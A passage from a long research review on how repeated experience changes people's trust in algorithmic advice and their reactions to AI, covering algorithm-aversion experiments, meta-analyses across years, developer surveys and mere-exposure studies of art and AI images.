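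The algorithm's errors interrupted this rise but did not end it. In a statistical model of all the choices, each additional round multiplied the odds of choosing the algorithm by about 1.3, while an error in the previous round multiplied them by about 0.64. One error therefore cancelled between one and two rounds of growth. Participants also seem to have accepted other people's experience in place of their own. Some were told at the start that earlier participants who mostly used the algorithm had earned €3.11 on average, compared with €2.40 for those who mostly did not. The participants who were told this chose the algorithm 73% of the time in the first two rounds, and their use of it did not rise detectably after that.

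Neither experiment included a human adviser, so they cannot show whether people would have warmed to one faster or slower. They do show that a poor start with an algorithm need not be permanent when people can see the results and the algorithm is clearly good.

### The adviser who is usually right

In the studies so far, an accurate adviser was also a profitable one to follow. This may not be true when some mistakes cost much more than others. *Learning to choose between advisors, algorithmic and human, over repeated interactions* examines what people learn in that case through five preregistered studies. The 1,351 participants were paid according to their choices.

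Suppose that someone must repeatedly choose between two options without knowing what they pay. These payoffs are invented for illustration:

| Option | Nine rounds in ten | One round in ten | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Risky | 4 | −16 | 2 |

The steady option pays more on average, but the risky one pays more in nine rounds out of ten. This person has two advisers. One maximizes expected value, the average payoff over the long run, so it always recommends the steady option. The other goes with whichever option is usually better, so it always recommends the risky one. Anyone who judges the advisers by how often each is right will prefer the second, even though following it earns less money on average.

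Even if she added up the payoffs, she might still prefer the worse adviser, because the disaster is rare. The chance that six rounds pass without one is 0.9⁶, or 53%, so if she judges the advisers by the last six rounds, the worse one will be ahead in total earnings slightly more often than not. She would need to remember many more rounds to see reliably that the steady option pays more.

In experiments, people who learn from repeated experience behave as if rare events hardly counted. Erev, Cohen and Yakobi (2022) discuss two explanations in *On the descriptive value of the reliance on small-samples assumption*. People may consult only a small sample of their past experiences, which often won't include the rare event. Alternatively, a substantial minority may react mostly to what has just happened. Either habit would favor the risky option in the example, since the most recent round makes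 it look better nine times in ten.

The first of the five studies collected advice from people who had experience with the choices. These advisers tended to favor the option that was better most of the time, even when it had a lower expected value. The other four studies paired their advice with advice from one of two algorithms. One maximized expected value, and the other picked whichever option was better most of the time. Participants chose repeatedly between lotteries whose payoffs they did not know, and had to learn which adviser to trust when the two disagreed.

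Participants consistently came to prefer the adviser that more strongly favored the option that was usually better. When the algorithm maximized expected value, the human adviser favored that option more, so participants shifted toward the human even though the algorithm's advice had the higher expected value. When the algorithm instead recommended the option that was usually better, it did so more strictly than the human advisers, and participants shifted toward the algorithm. Many had started out preferring one kind of adviser, and experience often reversed that preference.

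These results make it harder to treat algorithm aversion as a settled attitude. The same population can look averse to algorithms after one series of choices and appreciative after another, depending on which adviser happens to win more often. A relative shift toward or away from algorithms is therefore not evidence that people hold machines to a special standard. Participants seem to have applied the same rule to both kinds of adviser, and that rule was a poor guide to earnings.

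The pattern also depended on how easily participants could tell which adviser was better most of the time. If one adviser wins 90% of disagreements, it will almost certainly be ahead after ten of them. If it wins 55%, it has only an even chance of being ahead after ten, and a 23% chance of being tied. People can learn little about such advisers from a short series, so they may keep their initial preferences simply because nothing contradicts them.

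Judging by how often one option beats another is sensible when all mistakes are about equally serious, but dangerous when an adviser is usually a little better than the alternative and occasionally disastrous. If people judge AI systems this way, one like this could gain trust faster than its results deserve, though these studies used lotteries and did not test such systems.

People can also learn from feedback that advice is accurate without learning how much it is worth. Hanaki, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Overvaluing Algorithmic Advice*, asked people to forecast stock prices and state the most they would pay for advice. The computer then drew a random price, and anyone whose maximum was at least that high bought the advice at that price. People had no reason to exaggerate, because bidding more than the advice was worth could only add purchases that lost money.

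In the first experiment, participants offered more for an algorithm's forecasts than for those of financial experts or students, although the algorithm's were the worst. The second experiment compared the algorithm with the experts, and gave participants detailed feedback and repeated chances to revise their bids. They still overpaid, particularly for the algorithm. They adjusted their bids mainly to how much the advice improved their forecasts, and gave little weight to whether the improvement was worth the price. Each percentage point of error reduced a forecast's earnings by one point, so someone who paid five points for advice that cut the error by two percentage points would lose three points overall.

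People can also keep trusting human advisers too much after repeated contact. The Society for Personality and Social Psychology describes three experiments in which people predicted the price of a fictitious stock with help from advisers who performed above, at or below chance. Participants met each adviser several times and continued to overestimate them.

### Why rejection persists

People who turn down an algorithm's advice once are more likely to turn it down again. Gill and colleagues studied this in rock–paper–scissors, with 88 players who received advice from an algorithm for 50 rounds against unaided human opponents. In each round, players made a choice, saw the algorithm's recommendation, and then stayed or switched. The algorithm looked for patterns in the opponent's play, such as repeating a winning move.

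Players rejected about half of the recommendations that contradicted their own choice, and experience did not reduce this. The rate was 49% in the first 25 rounds and 51% in the last 25. But the gap between players who rejected many recommendations and those who rejected few widened as the game went on. The group with lower rejection rates outperformed its opponents, and the group with higher rates did worse than its opponents.

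After players followed a recommendation from the algorithm, they rejected the next one 21% of the time if they had won, 28% if they had drawn and 33% if they had lost, which is a reasonable way to react to results. After they rejected a recommendation, they rejected the next one 55% of the time if they had won, 56% if they had drawn and 39% if they had lost, so they treated a draw that followed their own judgment like a win.

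Some of this gap exists because certain players always reject more recommendations than others, but Gill and colleagues also compared each player with herself. After a draw, her odds of rejecting the next recommendation were about 74% higher if she had just rejected one than if she had just followed one.

A lack of feedback is unlikely to explain why players rejected advice, because the result of each round showed them what the other choice would have earned. They mostly discounted this information. After a win, what the other choice would have earned had no detectable effect on their next decision. After rejecting contradicting advice and losing, they became more likely to reject advice again. Seeing that the algorithm's move would have won only cancelled this increase.

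The algorithm's advantage was also hard to notice. Always following it would have raised a player's chance of winning a round from 30.8% to 35.2%, or about two extra wins in 50 rounds. A player would need an unusually good memory to detect that, so sticking with her own judgment was an understandable mistake. The experiment also doesn't show that the loop is specific to algorithms, because nobody received advice from a human.

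The loop could be stronger outside the laboratory, because people usually don't find out how rejected advice would have turned out. An editor who throws away an AI-written draft, for example, does not learn how readers would have received it. This lack of feedback produces the hot stove effect, in addition to the tendency, seen in the game, to discount missed gains.

A three-week experiment suggests that people do not always keep using a useful algorithm after trying it. In *Trade-offs in the design of financial algorithms*, Gaudeul and Giannetti (2023) built an artificial stock market where participants could trade three times a day from their own phones or computers. Participants traded alone for one week and with an algorithm for another, then chose how to trade in the third. With the algorithm, they were less prone to the disposition effect, a common and costly tendency to sell stocks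 that have risen and keep those that have fallen. Most still declined to use it in the third week.

People turned away from the algorithm mainly because they had succeeded when trading alone. In an exit survey, some of those who declined it said they did not want to give up control, and others wrongly believed that it had done worse than they had. Luck could easily produce that mistaken belief over a week, because even the best algorithm in the experiment made correct trades only 55% of the time, compared with 50% for doing nothing.

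People may also stick with a choice that favors the algorithm. TWI, an economics institute in Kreuzlingen, Switzerland, summarizes an experiment in which most people were happy from the start to let an algorithm that maximized expected value choose lotteries for them. In later rounds, people tended to keep to their decision, whether or not they had delegated. In settings like these, the first decision can matter a great deal because later experience does little to change it.

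### Algorithms described as learning

In the 2015 experiments on algorithm aversion, participants doubted that a model could learn from its mistakes. If that belief makes them unforgiving, telling them an algorithm learns should make them more willing to use it. *Preventing algorithm aversion* (2025) tested this in five studies with 1,167 participants, who were paid according to their results on financial or health-related tasks. Participants used algorithms labelled as "learning" more than unlabelled ones. Use of the labelled algorithms also increased more once the accuracy of the advice had improved past a certain threshold.

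A label saying that an algorithm learns gives people a reason to discount its old mistakes. Suppose an algorithm makes four errors in its first ten forecasts and none in its next ten. If it is a fixed formula, all twenty forecasts are equally relevant, and the best simple estimate of its error rate is 20%. If it learns, the last ten are better evidence about the next one, and the estimate should be lower. Someone who believes the label can therefore trust the algorithm sooner on the same evidence, without lowering her standards. The house-hunters who gave extra trust to a system that started badly may have inferred that it was learning without any label. But the label helps only if it is true, since people who believed it about a fixed formula would discount errors that are still relevant.

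Part of an early penalty may also come from a gut distrust of machines. People who know nothing else about an algorithm have little reason to override that feeling, but its record later gives them a better basis for judging it. This would help explain why aversion faded in the crowdfunding experiment, where participants saw the algorithm's results after every round. If so, aversion should last longer where results are hidden or noisy, as they were on the artificial stock market.

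### Repeated advice from language models

Most of the algorithms in these studies were simple. For the crowdfunding algorithm, Freisinger and colleagues fitted a logistic regression, a standard statistical formula, to 74 projects. The housing system showed either the correct house or one from a fixed list of wrong ones. Such tools only give an answer, whereas a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can also generate arguments for its answer and replies to a user's doubts. Repeated conversation might therefore build trust that the model's past accuracy doesn't justify.

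*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested how much people relied on language models that were always helpful, always wrong or a mixture of the two. When participants learned the correct answers, they relied more on the more reliable models, much as people do with numerical advice. With this feedback, a helpful model persuaded them 67% of the time. The pattern was the same when participants received fixed written hints instead of a conversation, which suggests that conversation itself did not build extra trust.

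However, reliance was slow to disappear. It fell to a level indistinguishable from chance, 21%, only among people who were already very confident in their own answer and had learned that the model was consistently unhelpful.

People may also rate a language model highly without acting on its advice. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, had participants discuss a charitable donation with a chatbot or another person. Participants judged the chatbot more rational, trustworthy and convincing, and also more sycophantic, but their donations did not differ. The study covered only a single conversation, so it suggests how much people may trust a language model at first, but not how repeated use changes that trust. Longer studies have begun to appear, but some measure other outcomes. *Tailored to you* (2026), for instance, cites evidence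 that prolonged exposure to sycophantic advice can affect how satisfied people are with their social lives.

Writing with a language model offers even less feedback than answering factual questions, because there is no answer key. *Authorship Drift* (2026) tracked people's trust in a model and their confidence in their own ability during a writing session. On a seven-point scale, trust rose by an average of 0.11 points per turn, and self-confidence fell by about the same amount. At that rate, trust would gain more than two points on self-confidence over ten turns. The ratings don't measure whether the model deserved the extra trust. But people decide whether to take advice partly by comparing the adviser with themselves, so a writer could accept more of a model's text because she thinks less of her own, even if the model has not improved.

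## Two decades of experiments compared by year

Experiments that follow the same people rarely last longer than a few weeks, so researchers have to compare experiments from different years to look for changes over decades. Each experiment has its own comparison between AI and a human. A change in the typical result could therefore mean that people in general have come to judge AI differently, even if nobody took part twice.

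In *Not all AI is created equal* (2025), Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela did this with a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many studies. They collected 440 effect sizes from 172 studies with 76,142 participants, and shared the data and code in *Welcome To Our Meta-Analysis Online Repository* (2025). Each effect size is a Cohen's d, a difference between two averages measured in standard deviations:

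d = (average response to AI − average response to a human) / standard deviation

A negative d means people responded worse to the AI than to humans. The average was −0.21, which is small. If one person rated an AI and another rated a human doing the same job, the human would get the higher rating about 56% of the time. Because d subtracts the response to humans, a change in d between periods is a shift in the response to AI relative to the response to humans, in standard deviations.

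### The trend

A meta-regression tests whether effect sizes vary with some feature of the studies, in this case the year of publication. In its simplest form, it fits a line:

d = β₀ + β₁ × year + differences between studies + sampling error

The slope, β₁, is the average change in d per year. A slope of 0.02 would mean that d rises by 0.2 over a decade. Larger studies get more weight because they have less sampling error. The model includes a term for differences between studies because people may react very differently to a robot surgeon and a film recommendation, even in the same year.

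Zehnle and colleagues found that responses to AI became less negative over time, a statistically significant trend (p = 0.001). Because a straight line can't show when the change happened, they also estimated the effect size (d) for four periods, both for all responses together and separately for judgments of competence or performance, feelings, and behavior. Behavior here often means only what people intend to do.

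| Published | Effect sizes | All responses | Competence | Feelings | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2010 | 14 | −0.33 | −0.51 | −0.09 | −0.71 |
| 2010–2014 | 29 | −0.47 | −0.40 | −0.72 | no estimate |
| 2015–2019 | 97 | −0.42 | −0.31 | −0.60 | −0.32 |
| From 2020 | 300 | −0.12 | +0.02 | −0.17 | −0.19 |

Across all responses, most of the change was a single step of 0.30 around 2020. The three earlier periods are too uncertain to rank, especially the first, which has only 14 effect sizes. Judgments of competence, by contrast, improved from each period to the next and ended up indistinguishable from zero. The evidence of recent change is weakest for behavior, which moved by 0.13 between the last two periods, well within the margin of error.

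In the latest period, people judged AI about as competent as a human, but they still felt slightly worse about it and were slightly less willing to use it. Under the threshold model, this looks as if people still set a higher cut-off for AI even though they no longer believe it is worse. Similarly, in the 2015 experiments on algorithm aversion, many people bet on themselves even though they thought the model was better. However, the competence and behavior estimates come partly from different studies, and people can prefer a human for reasons unrelated to quality, such as privacy or company.

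### Testing the idea that society has grown used to AI

The overall estimates show resistance falling in a step around 2020 more than declining steadily, and whatever caused that step had mostly happened before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Esade's *Not all AI is created equal*, an article from Valenzuela's business school with the same title as the paper, describes a steady decline in resistance, "especially since 2022". The shared dataset has very little evidence about that period. Its latest publication year is 2023, and experiments usually take a year or more to publish, so few of the participants can have spent much time with a modern chatbot.

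None of this rules out growing familiarity as a cause, but the participants and the AI also changed over the years.

Improvements in AI could explain much of the trend in competence judgments, even if people's standards stayed the same. For 275 of the 440 effect sizes, the dataset doesn't record how well the AI performed compared with the human. Participants in those experiments presumably relied on their existing beliefs about AI, and the word "algorithm" brought to mind a more capable system in 2022 than in 2012. People who rate AI as more competent because it has improved are well calibrated about its competence.

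A better test would use only experiments that described the AI and the human as performing equally well. The 102 effect sizes from such experiments average −0.23, so people penalize AI even at equal performance. A decline in this penalty over the years as well would be much stronger evidence of a changed standard, and other researchers could check for it with the shared data.

The experiments also changed. People judged AI 0.27 standard deviations worse than a human expert, but about the same as a non-expert (0.01). Suppose these attitudes stay the same, but researchers compare AI with non-experts in 10% of early experiments and 50% of later ones. The average would rise from −0.24 to −0.13, and a meta-regression would show a trend toward acceptance.

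This explanation can account for at most about a quarter of the observed increase. Only 83 of the 440 effect sizes involve non-experts, and even if all 83 belonged to the latest period, they would raise its average by about 0.08.

Three other features could add to this. People responded much worse to AI described as a robot (−0.83) than to AI under other names. They also responded worse to AI with extensive autonomy (−0.28) than to AI with limited autonomy (−0.05), and worse when the same participants judged both the AI and the human (−0.38) than when separate groups did (−0.19). If all four features had changed as much as the counts allow, and their effects added up, the average would have risen by about 0.26, close to the whole step, but such a complete change is very unlikely. Changes in the mix of experiments probably account for part of the trend, and could also have hidden some of it.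 Online samples, for instance, tended to be more negative than others, so a move toward online research would have pushed the average down.

All of this is hard to settle because results vary so much between studies. The average of −0.21 is fairly precise (95% confidence interval −0.29 to −0.14), but the 95% prediction interval for a new study runs from about −1.2 to +0.8. This implies a standard deviation of about 0.5 between settings, so people would favor the AI in roughly a third of them. The step around 2020 is smaller than the typical difference between settings.

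It is also unclear how well the trend holds outside experiments. Only 21 effect sizes come from field settings. They average −0.25, but with so few, the true average could be anywhere from about −0.54 to +0.04.

### A second estimate of the trend

Li, Lai and Wang (2025), in *From Tools to Agents*, tried to control for the changing mix of experiments. Their meta-analysis covers 287 effect sizes and 119,358 people, with an average d of −0.15. They estimated the effect of publication year in a regression with 21 other variables, including whether the AI advised or acted, whether the task raised moral questions, and whether the study measured behavior or attitudes.

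Acceptance still rose by 0.020 per year (p = 0.027). Over a decade that amounts to 0.20, with a margin of error running from about 0.02 to 0.38. Behavior was again less favorable than attitudes, by 0.27 after adjusting for the other variables.

This makes it less likely that the trend is due only to changes in the experiments. But the 21 variables don't include whether the human in the comparison was an expert. The adjustment for quality is crude, since it records only whether participants saw the AI as more capable than a human, which was true of 21 effect sizes. If AI went from much worse than a human to slightly worse, the variable would not change. The two meta-analyses cover much the same field, so they probably share many experiments and should not count as independent confirmation.

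Li and colleagues expected acceptance to rise because people get used to AI as it becomes part of daily life. Their result is consistent with that explanation, but steady improvement in AI would explain it equally well.

### Art, and why age is a poor substitute for exposure

Alwin de Rooij of Tilburg University pooled experiments on visual art in *Bias Against Artificial Intelligence in Visual Art* (2025). The experiments compared responses to art labeled as AI-made with responses to art labeled as human-made or not labeled. Such experiments measure the AI label penalty, the drop in ratings when people believe that identical work comes from AI.

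According to Dolan (2026), in *Bias against AI art is so deep*, de Rooij extracted 191 effect sizes from experiments published between January 2017 and September 2024. He sorted responses into three groups, which contain 159 effect sizes between them:

| Type of response | Examples | Studies | Effect sizes | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensory | Color, shape | 6 | 16 | Small |
| Emotional | Beauty, awe, liking | 27 | 94 | Small |
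| Meaning | Skill, creativity, profundity | 26 | 49 | Moderate |

The largest penalty was for meaning, which includes how much skill people think a work required. The finding that the penalty for competence has reached zero is an average across all tasks, so it could be a bad guide to any particular kind of AI work. For example, people may accept that AI can forecast sales as well as a person and still give it little credit for a painting.

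The penalty was larger in studies with older participants, which de Rooij interprets as a possible generational shift. He also compares the bias to early anxieties about photography and suggests that it may be transitional. The experiments did not establish how much AI art anyone had seen, and age is not a reliable measure of exposure, so the results don't show that younger people are more lenient because they have seen more AI art.

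Suppose the penalty is 0.2 among 25-year-olds today and 0.5 among 55-year-olds. If the difference is between generations, the younger group will still show a penalty of 0.2 ten years from now. The average penalty would still shrink as younger people replaced older ones, even if no one changed their mind. If people become more suspicious of AI art as they age, the younger group's penalty will have risen to about 0.3 in ten years. If exposure reduces the penalty, it will have fallen in both groups. All three explanations fit today's figures, so telling them apart requires data from more than one year.

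The age difference may also come from how researchers recruit. University laboratories often recruit students, while online studies tend to attract a wider range of ages. Dolan reports that the bias was stronger in online studies than in laboratories or galleries, so some of the apparent effect of age could be an effect of setting, or the reverse. The two broader meta-analyses found no detectable relationship between participants' average age and their response to AI, so if the age difference is real, it may be specific to art.

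### Asking developers the same questions every year

Surveys that repeat a question each year avoid some of the problems of pooling unrelated experiments. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has asked about AI in its annual survey since 2023. The table combines figures from Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) and *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), and from *New data from Stack Overflow shows widening gap* (2024) by Prosus, which owns the site.

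| Year | Use AI tools | View them favorably | Trust their output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% | 77% | |
| 2024 | 62% | 72% | 43% |
| 2025 | 79% | 60% | 31% |
| 2026 | New question | 62% | New answer options |

Use and approval moved in opposite directions until 2025. Use rose by 35 percentage points in two years, while the share of developers with a favorable view fell by 17 points. Approval then recovered slightly in 2026. AI coding tools improved throughout this period, so the decline in approval is some evidence that developers' standards rose. But developers may also have started giving AI harder tasks, on which it fails more often.

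Stack Overflow's surveys can't be used to tell whether developers' trust in AI rose or fell in 2026, because the answer options changed. Stack Overflow reports that 87% of developers had some level of trust in AI output that year, "a huge increase from 31% last year". Its *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) used a scale from "highly trust" to "highly distrust", with a neutral option that 27% of people chose. In 2026, the most popular answer, at 48%, was "I trust it when I can easily verify the output", which someone who distrusts AI and checks everything could also choose. If only people who trust AI "for many tasks" count, the 2026 figure is 23%.

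Developers who use AI daily rate it more highly than other developers do, but trust in AI fell between 2024 and 2025 as its use spread. In 2025, 49% of daily users trusted AI, compared with 30% of weekly users, according to Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026). In 2026, 71% of daily users viewed AI favorably, compared with 62% of all respondents, according to Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). Frequent use might build trust, but people who trust AI also have more reason to use it every day. If use reliably built trust and nothing else changed, trust should have grown as AI spread. Because it fell, either this selection effect explains much of the gap between daily and weekly users or something else was pushing trust down.

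Favorable views of AI fell even faster among people learning to code, most of whom are presumably young, than among developers overall. The share of learners with a favorable view dropped from 72% in 2024 to 53% in 2025, even as the share using AI rose from 63% to 73%. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that growing up around AI makes people steadily more lenient toward it.

Still, the survey doesn't track the same people over time. Stack Overflow recruits respondents mainly through its own channels, so frequent visitors are more likely to take part (Waters, 2026, *Stack Overflow Survey*). The number of responses fell from over 49,000 in 2025 to about 31,000 in 2026, and the developers who left may have been the ones who now take their questions to AI. Other changes in 2026 included a new question about use and a new way of identifying professional developers (Our World in Data, 2026,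 *Share of professional software developers using AI tools*). The questions about favorability and trust also cover only AI, so the answers can't show a relative shift.

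## Looking at the same pictures again and again

Surveys and meta-analyses can cover years of contact with AI, but the people, the questions and the AI all change during that time. Psychologists avoid these problems by showing people the same picture several times. The picture can't improve between viewings, so if people come to like it more or less, the change comes from them. But these experiments cover only the narrowest kind of exposure, seeing the same item again.

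### Why familiarity can increase liking

In 1968, the psychologist Robert Zajonc described the mere-exposure effect, in which repetition alone makes people like something more. The thing they see doesn't need to have any merit or meaning. Cutting (2003), in *Gustave Caillebotte, French Impressionism, and mere exposure*, cites a 1989 meta-analysis by Robert Bornstein that found the effect for things like polygons, nonsense words and line drawings. The effect can occur even when people don't remember having seen the thing before.

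Liking doesn't keep rising forever, though. A 2017 meta-analysis of 268 curves from 81 articles found that it tends to rise and then fall, at least for things people see. The simplest curve with this shape is

liking after n viewings = a + bn − cn²

where a is the initial liking and b and c are positive. Liking peaks after b/(2c) viewings. If b is 0.10 and c is 0.005, it peaks at ten viewings and is back where it started at twenty. Two experiments with the same picture could therefore reach opposite conclusions if one compared no viewings with ten and the other compared ten with twenty.

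The most popular explanation for the rise is ease of processing, or fluency. A viewer can make sense of a picture more easily when she has seen it before, and she may mistake this ease for a quality of the picture. *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure* reviews evidence that people evaluate things more positively when those things are easy to process. People also use ease as a clue to whether a statement is true, so repetition could affect what they believe as well as what they like.

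Another explanation, roughly the two-factor theory that Daniel Berlyne published in 1970, also accounts for the fall. New things make people slightly wary, and the wariness fades when nothing bad happens. But boredom builds up too, and eventually outweighs the benefit of feeling less wary. *The Roles of Implicit and Explicit Memory on Aesthetic Experiences* (Smith, 2025) describes the theory as a combination of habituation and tedium. The 2017 meta-analysis concluded that no existing theory adequately explains the data.

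None of these explanations requires anyone's standard to change. In the threshold model, fluency and boredom change a viewer's impression of a particular picture, but the cut-off for approving pictures can stay the same.

### Impressionists and Thomas Kinkade

Cutting tested whether mere exposure helps keep famous paintings famous. He paired Impressionist paintings by the same artist, with similar styles and subjects, and counted how often each had appeared in books in Cornell University's libraries. Adults tended to prefer the painting that had appeared more often, although participants in the first study recognized fewer than 3% of the pictures. Children, who have had less time to see reproductions, showed no such preference.

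Publishers may print the better paintings more often. To test this, Cutting showed a class the less-published painting from each of 51 pairs four times over a semester, and the more-published one once. Each appeared for about two seconds, without comment. When 116 students then chose between the paintings in each pair, they picked the more-published one 48% of the time. Students who had judged the same pairs two years earlier, without the classroom viewings, had picked it 57% of the time.

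Quality alone can't explain this difference, because the paintings were the same. But the extra viewings only brought the students to an even split, and students were not randomly assigned to the two classes.

Cutting used only paintings from a celebrated movement, so his experiment couldn't show how repeated viewing affects people's opinions of bad art. Meskin, Phelan and colleagues (2013), in *Mere Exposure to Bad Art*, tested this with paintings by John Everett Millais, a respected Victorian artist, and Thomas Kinkade, an American painter whose work critics have called kitsch. According to *University of Tennessee lecturer investigates response to 'bad' art* (2013), 57 students saw some paintings more often than others over seven weeks of classes, then rated all 60 images on a ten-point scale.

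The more often students had seen a Kinkade painting, the less they liked it. For Millais, the Tennessee article reports no significant change, but the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it* reports that students liked his paintings more after exposure. The evidence that repetition made students like the good paintings more is therefore weaker than the evidence that it made them like the bad ones less.

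### Can exposure reveal quality?

Meskin and colleagues argue that repeated viewing let students notice what was wrong with the Kinkade paintings, such as garish colors and hackneyed imagery. Meskin compares this to drinking a badly made beer, whose faults may not be obvious from the first sip.

A small calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a viewer assumes that any new picture deserves 5 out of 10, and gives this assumption as much weight as four looks at the picture. Her average rating will then be

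rating after n looks = (4 × 5 + n × q) / (4 + n)

where q is the rating that the picture would earn from her after long study. If q is 3, her rating drops to 4 after four looks and 3.5 after twelve. If q is 7, it rises to 6 and then 6.5. She has become better informed about each picture, but no stricter or more lenient.

This possibility matters for AI pictures because some have faults that are easy to miss at a glance, such as malformed hands. Someone who turns against an AI picture on the fifth viewing may have just noticed such a fault, while applying the same standard as on the first.

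The Kinkade experiment supports this argument only modestly. It had one artist for each level of quality, so any other difference between Kinkade and Millais could have caused the result. For example, bright and sentimental pictures might become boring sooner whether or not they are bad. The classification also relied largely on the judgment of the researchers and critics.

Repetition might also strengthen whatever reaction people had at the start. Cutting mentions a 1972 experiment in which the effect of exposure to abstract paintings depended on whether people had initially responded favorably. In *Mere Exposure Leads to Less Liking for Negative Stimuli*, Pestonji-Dixon, Graf and Tran (2019) found that repetition lowered liking for negative images even when they were shown too briefly for people to see consciously. Those participants could hardly have been studying the images for faults.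 Meskin and colleagues reply that the Kinkade paintings were not "negative" in the usual psychological sense.

The way researchers choose bad art can also make these experiments circular. In *How do you know if 'bad' art really is bad?*, Meskin and colleagues describe looking for more bad art to use in follow-up experiments. They considered the painter Armen Eloyan but dropped him because they had come to like his paintings. If researchers discard any bad art that they come to like with familiarity, viewers are more likely to like the remaining works less as they see them more, and the experiment will seem to confirm the researchers' theory.

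The two sides disagree less than their experiments suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Aesthetics and Cognitive Science* reports that Cutting later broadly agreed with the Kinkade study, with some reservations about its methods. Cutting never claimed that exposure alone shapes taste, and Meskin and colleagues don't deny that it has some influence.

### Repeated viewing of AI pictures

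Smith ran the most direct tests of repetition with AI art, in a series that also covered other images. The table shows, in standard deviations, how ratings of repeated images differed from ratings of new ones.

| Images | People | Viewings | Rating | Difference for repeated images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract paintings | 82 | 3 | Liking | −0.02 |
| Abstract paintings | 84 | 3 | How moving | −0.23 |
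| Chinese characters | 36 | 5 | Beauty | +0.12 |
| AI pictures | 88 | 3 | Liking | +0.06 |
| AI pictures | 88 | 3 | Seems human-made | +0.15 |
| AI pictures, replication | 303 | 3 | Liking | +0.04 |
| AI pictures, replication | 303 | 3 | Seems human-made | +0.03 |

For the AI experiments, Smith used DALL·E 2, an early image generator from OpenAI, to make 42 surrealist landscapes. Participants saw a random half of them three times each, for three seconds at a time. Smith then falsely told participants that digital artists had made some of the pictures and AI had made others. Participants rated how much they liked each of the 42 pictures and whether they thought AI or a human had made it, on a five-point scale from "definitely AI" to "definitely human".

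In the first experiment, people thought the repeated pictures were slightly more likely to be human-made. Smith had predicted this by analogy with the illusory truth effect, in which statements seem truer when people have heard them before. But the effect was small and uncertain, so she repeated the experiment with over three times as many people. This time the effect almost disappeared, with a 95% credible interval from about zero to 0.07 standard deviations.

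The first result is also uncertain because the dissertation's table of averages contradicts the text, showing lower "human" ratings for repeated pictures. This is probably a copying error, since several figures in the table duplicate those from an earlier experiment, but the larger experiment is better evidence either way.

Three brief viewings therefore seem to barely change how people judge an AI picture. Smith notes that both major meta-analyses of mere exposure found no reliable effect for paintings, so this result doesn't show that AI art is unusually resistant to familiarity. Her test with Chinese characters, which have often produced the effect in other laboratories, was also inconclusive, perhaps because it had only 36 participants.

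Smith's viewings may also have been too close together. Cutting spread his over a semester, whereas Smith's participants saw everything in one session of about 15 minutes. Smith suggests that people may need time between viewings, perhaps to form separate memories of a picture. If so, we can learn little from her experiments about images that people see once a week on social media.

The only clear effect in the series was that people found abstract paintings less moving after three viewings, even though they liked them just as much. Smith did not ask how moving the AI pictures were, so it is unclear whether they lose this quality faster or slower than human art. She also included no human-made pictures in the AI experiments, so those experiments can't show whether repeated viewing changes how people judge AI pictures relative to human ones.

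### Repetition and belief

Seeing AI pictures repeatedly can make them more believable, even if it doesn't make them more likable. In *Registered report*, Grinfeld, De keersmaecker and colleagues (2026) showed people a mixture of genuine and AI-generated images, then asked them to judge the credibility of images they had already seen and new ones. People found the repeated images more credible, whether they were genuine or AI-generated. A journal reviews the plan for a registered report before the results are known, so the researchers had little room to choose a favorable analysis afterwards.

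This doesn't contradict Smith's replication, because the participants answered different questions. According to Tel Aviv University's *Seeing Is Believing?*, "credible" here meant that an image seemed to show a real person, place or event, whereas Smith's participants judged who had painted an imaginary landscape. A vague feeling of having seen an event before may seem like evidence that it happened, but it is a poor clue to whether a painter was human.

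The believability effect is a change in judgment that people would probably not endorse, since having seen an image a few minutes ago is no evidence that it is genuine. But the effect seems to have little to do with AI. Repetition made genuine images more believable too, so people became readier to believe familiar images in general rather than more lenient toward AI.

The effect was also stronger among skeptical participants, who rated images as less credible overall, according to Tel Aviv University. Lead researcher Grinfeld and his colleagues think skeptical people might rely more on repetition as a sign of truth. Another possible explanation is that people who already believe most images have less room to raise their ratings.

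Averages like these can hide large differences between people. *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time* (De Keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments in which 543 people made 108,600 judgments of truth during five sessions over 33 days. Repetition consistently influenced some of them more than others. A small average effect for AI pictures could likewise come from a few people who are easily swayed and many who are unaffected.

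### Seeing AI art and accepting AI as an artist

Malecki, Messingschlager and Appel (2025), in *The impact of exposure to generative AI art on aesthetic appreciation*, tested whether seeing a picture they know is by AI makes people more accepting of AI art in general. They randomly divided 470 Americans into three groups. People in two of the groups each saw one of three pictures made with the image generator Midjourney. The researchers attributed the pictures to AI for one group and to an invented human artist for the other. The third group saw no picture. Everyone then answered questions about AI and careers in art.

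The AI label lowered appreciation of the picture by 0.47 standard deviations, similar to the penalty in de Rooij's pooled experiments on visual art. But seeing a picture attributed to AI had no detectable effect on whether people accepted AI as an artist, thought it had a mind or felt threatened by it. On a seven-point scale, acceptance of AI as an artist averaged 2.66 among people who saw a picture labelled as AI-made and 2.36 among people who saw none. That difference could easily be due to chance, though the study was too small to reliably detect effects below about 0.29 standard deviations.

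Among people who saw the picture credited to AI, those who appreciated it more were also more accepting of AI as an artist (r = 0.49). This correlation was close to zero when the label credited a human. Malecki and colleagues suggest that viewers may have to think AI art is good before it can change their minds about AI. But the effect could just as well run in the other direction, because people who already accept AI as an artist are likely to enjoy its work more.

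The study also offers a little evidence about longer exposure, since the label's effect did not detectably depend on whether people had prior experience with generative AI. If familiarity steadily reduced the penalty, experienced people should have shown a smaller one. However, the study did not randomly assign that experience.

### Learning how the pictures are made

People who see a lot of AI art also tend to hear about how it is made, including complaints that companies trained their systems on artists' work without permission. This could make them less accepting of AI art even if they enjoy looking at it.

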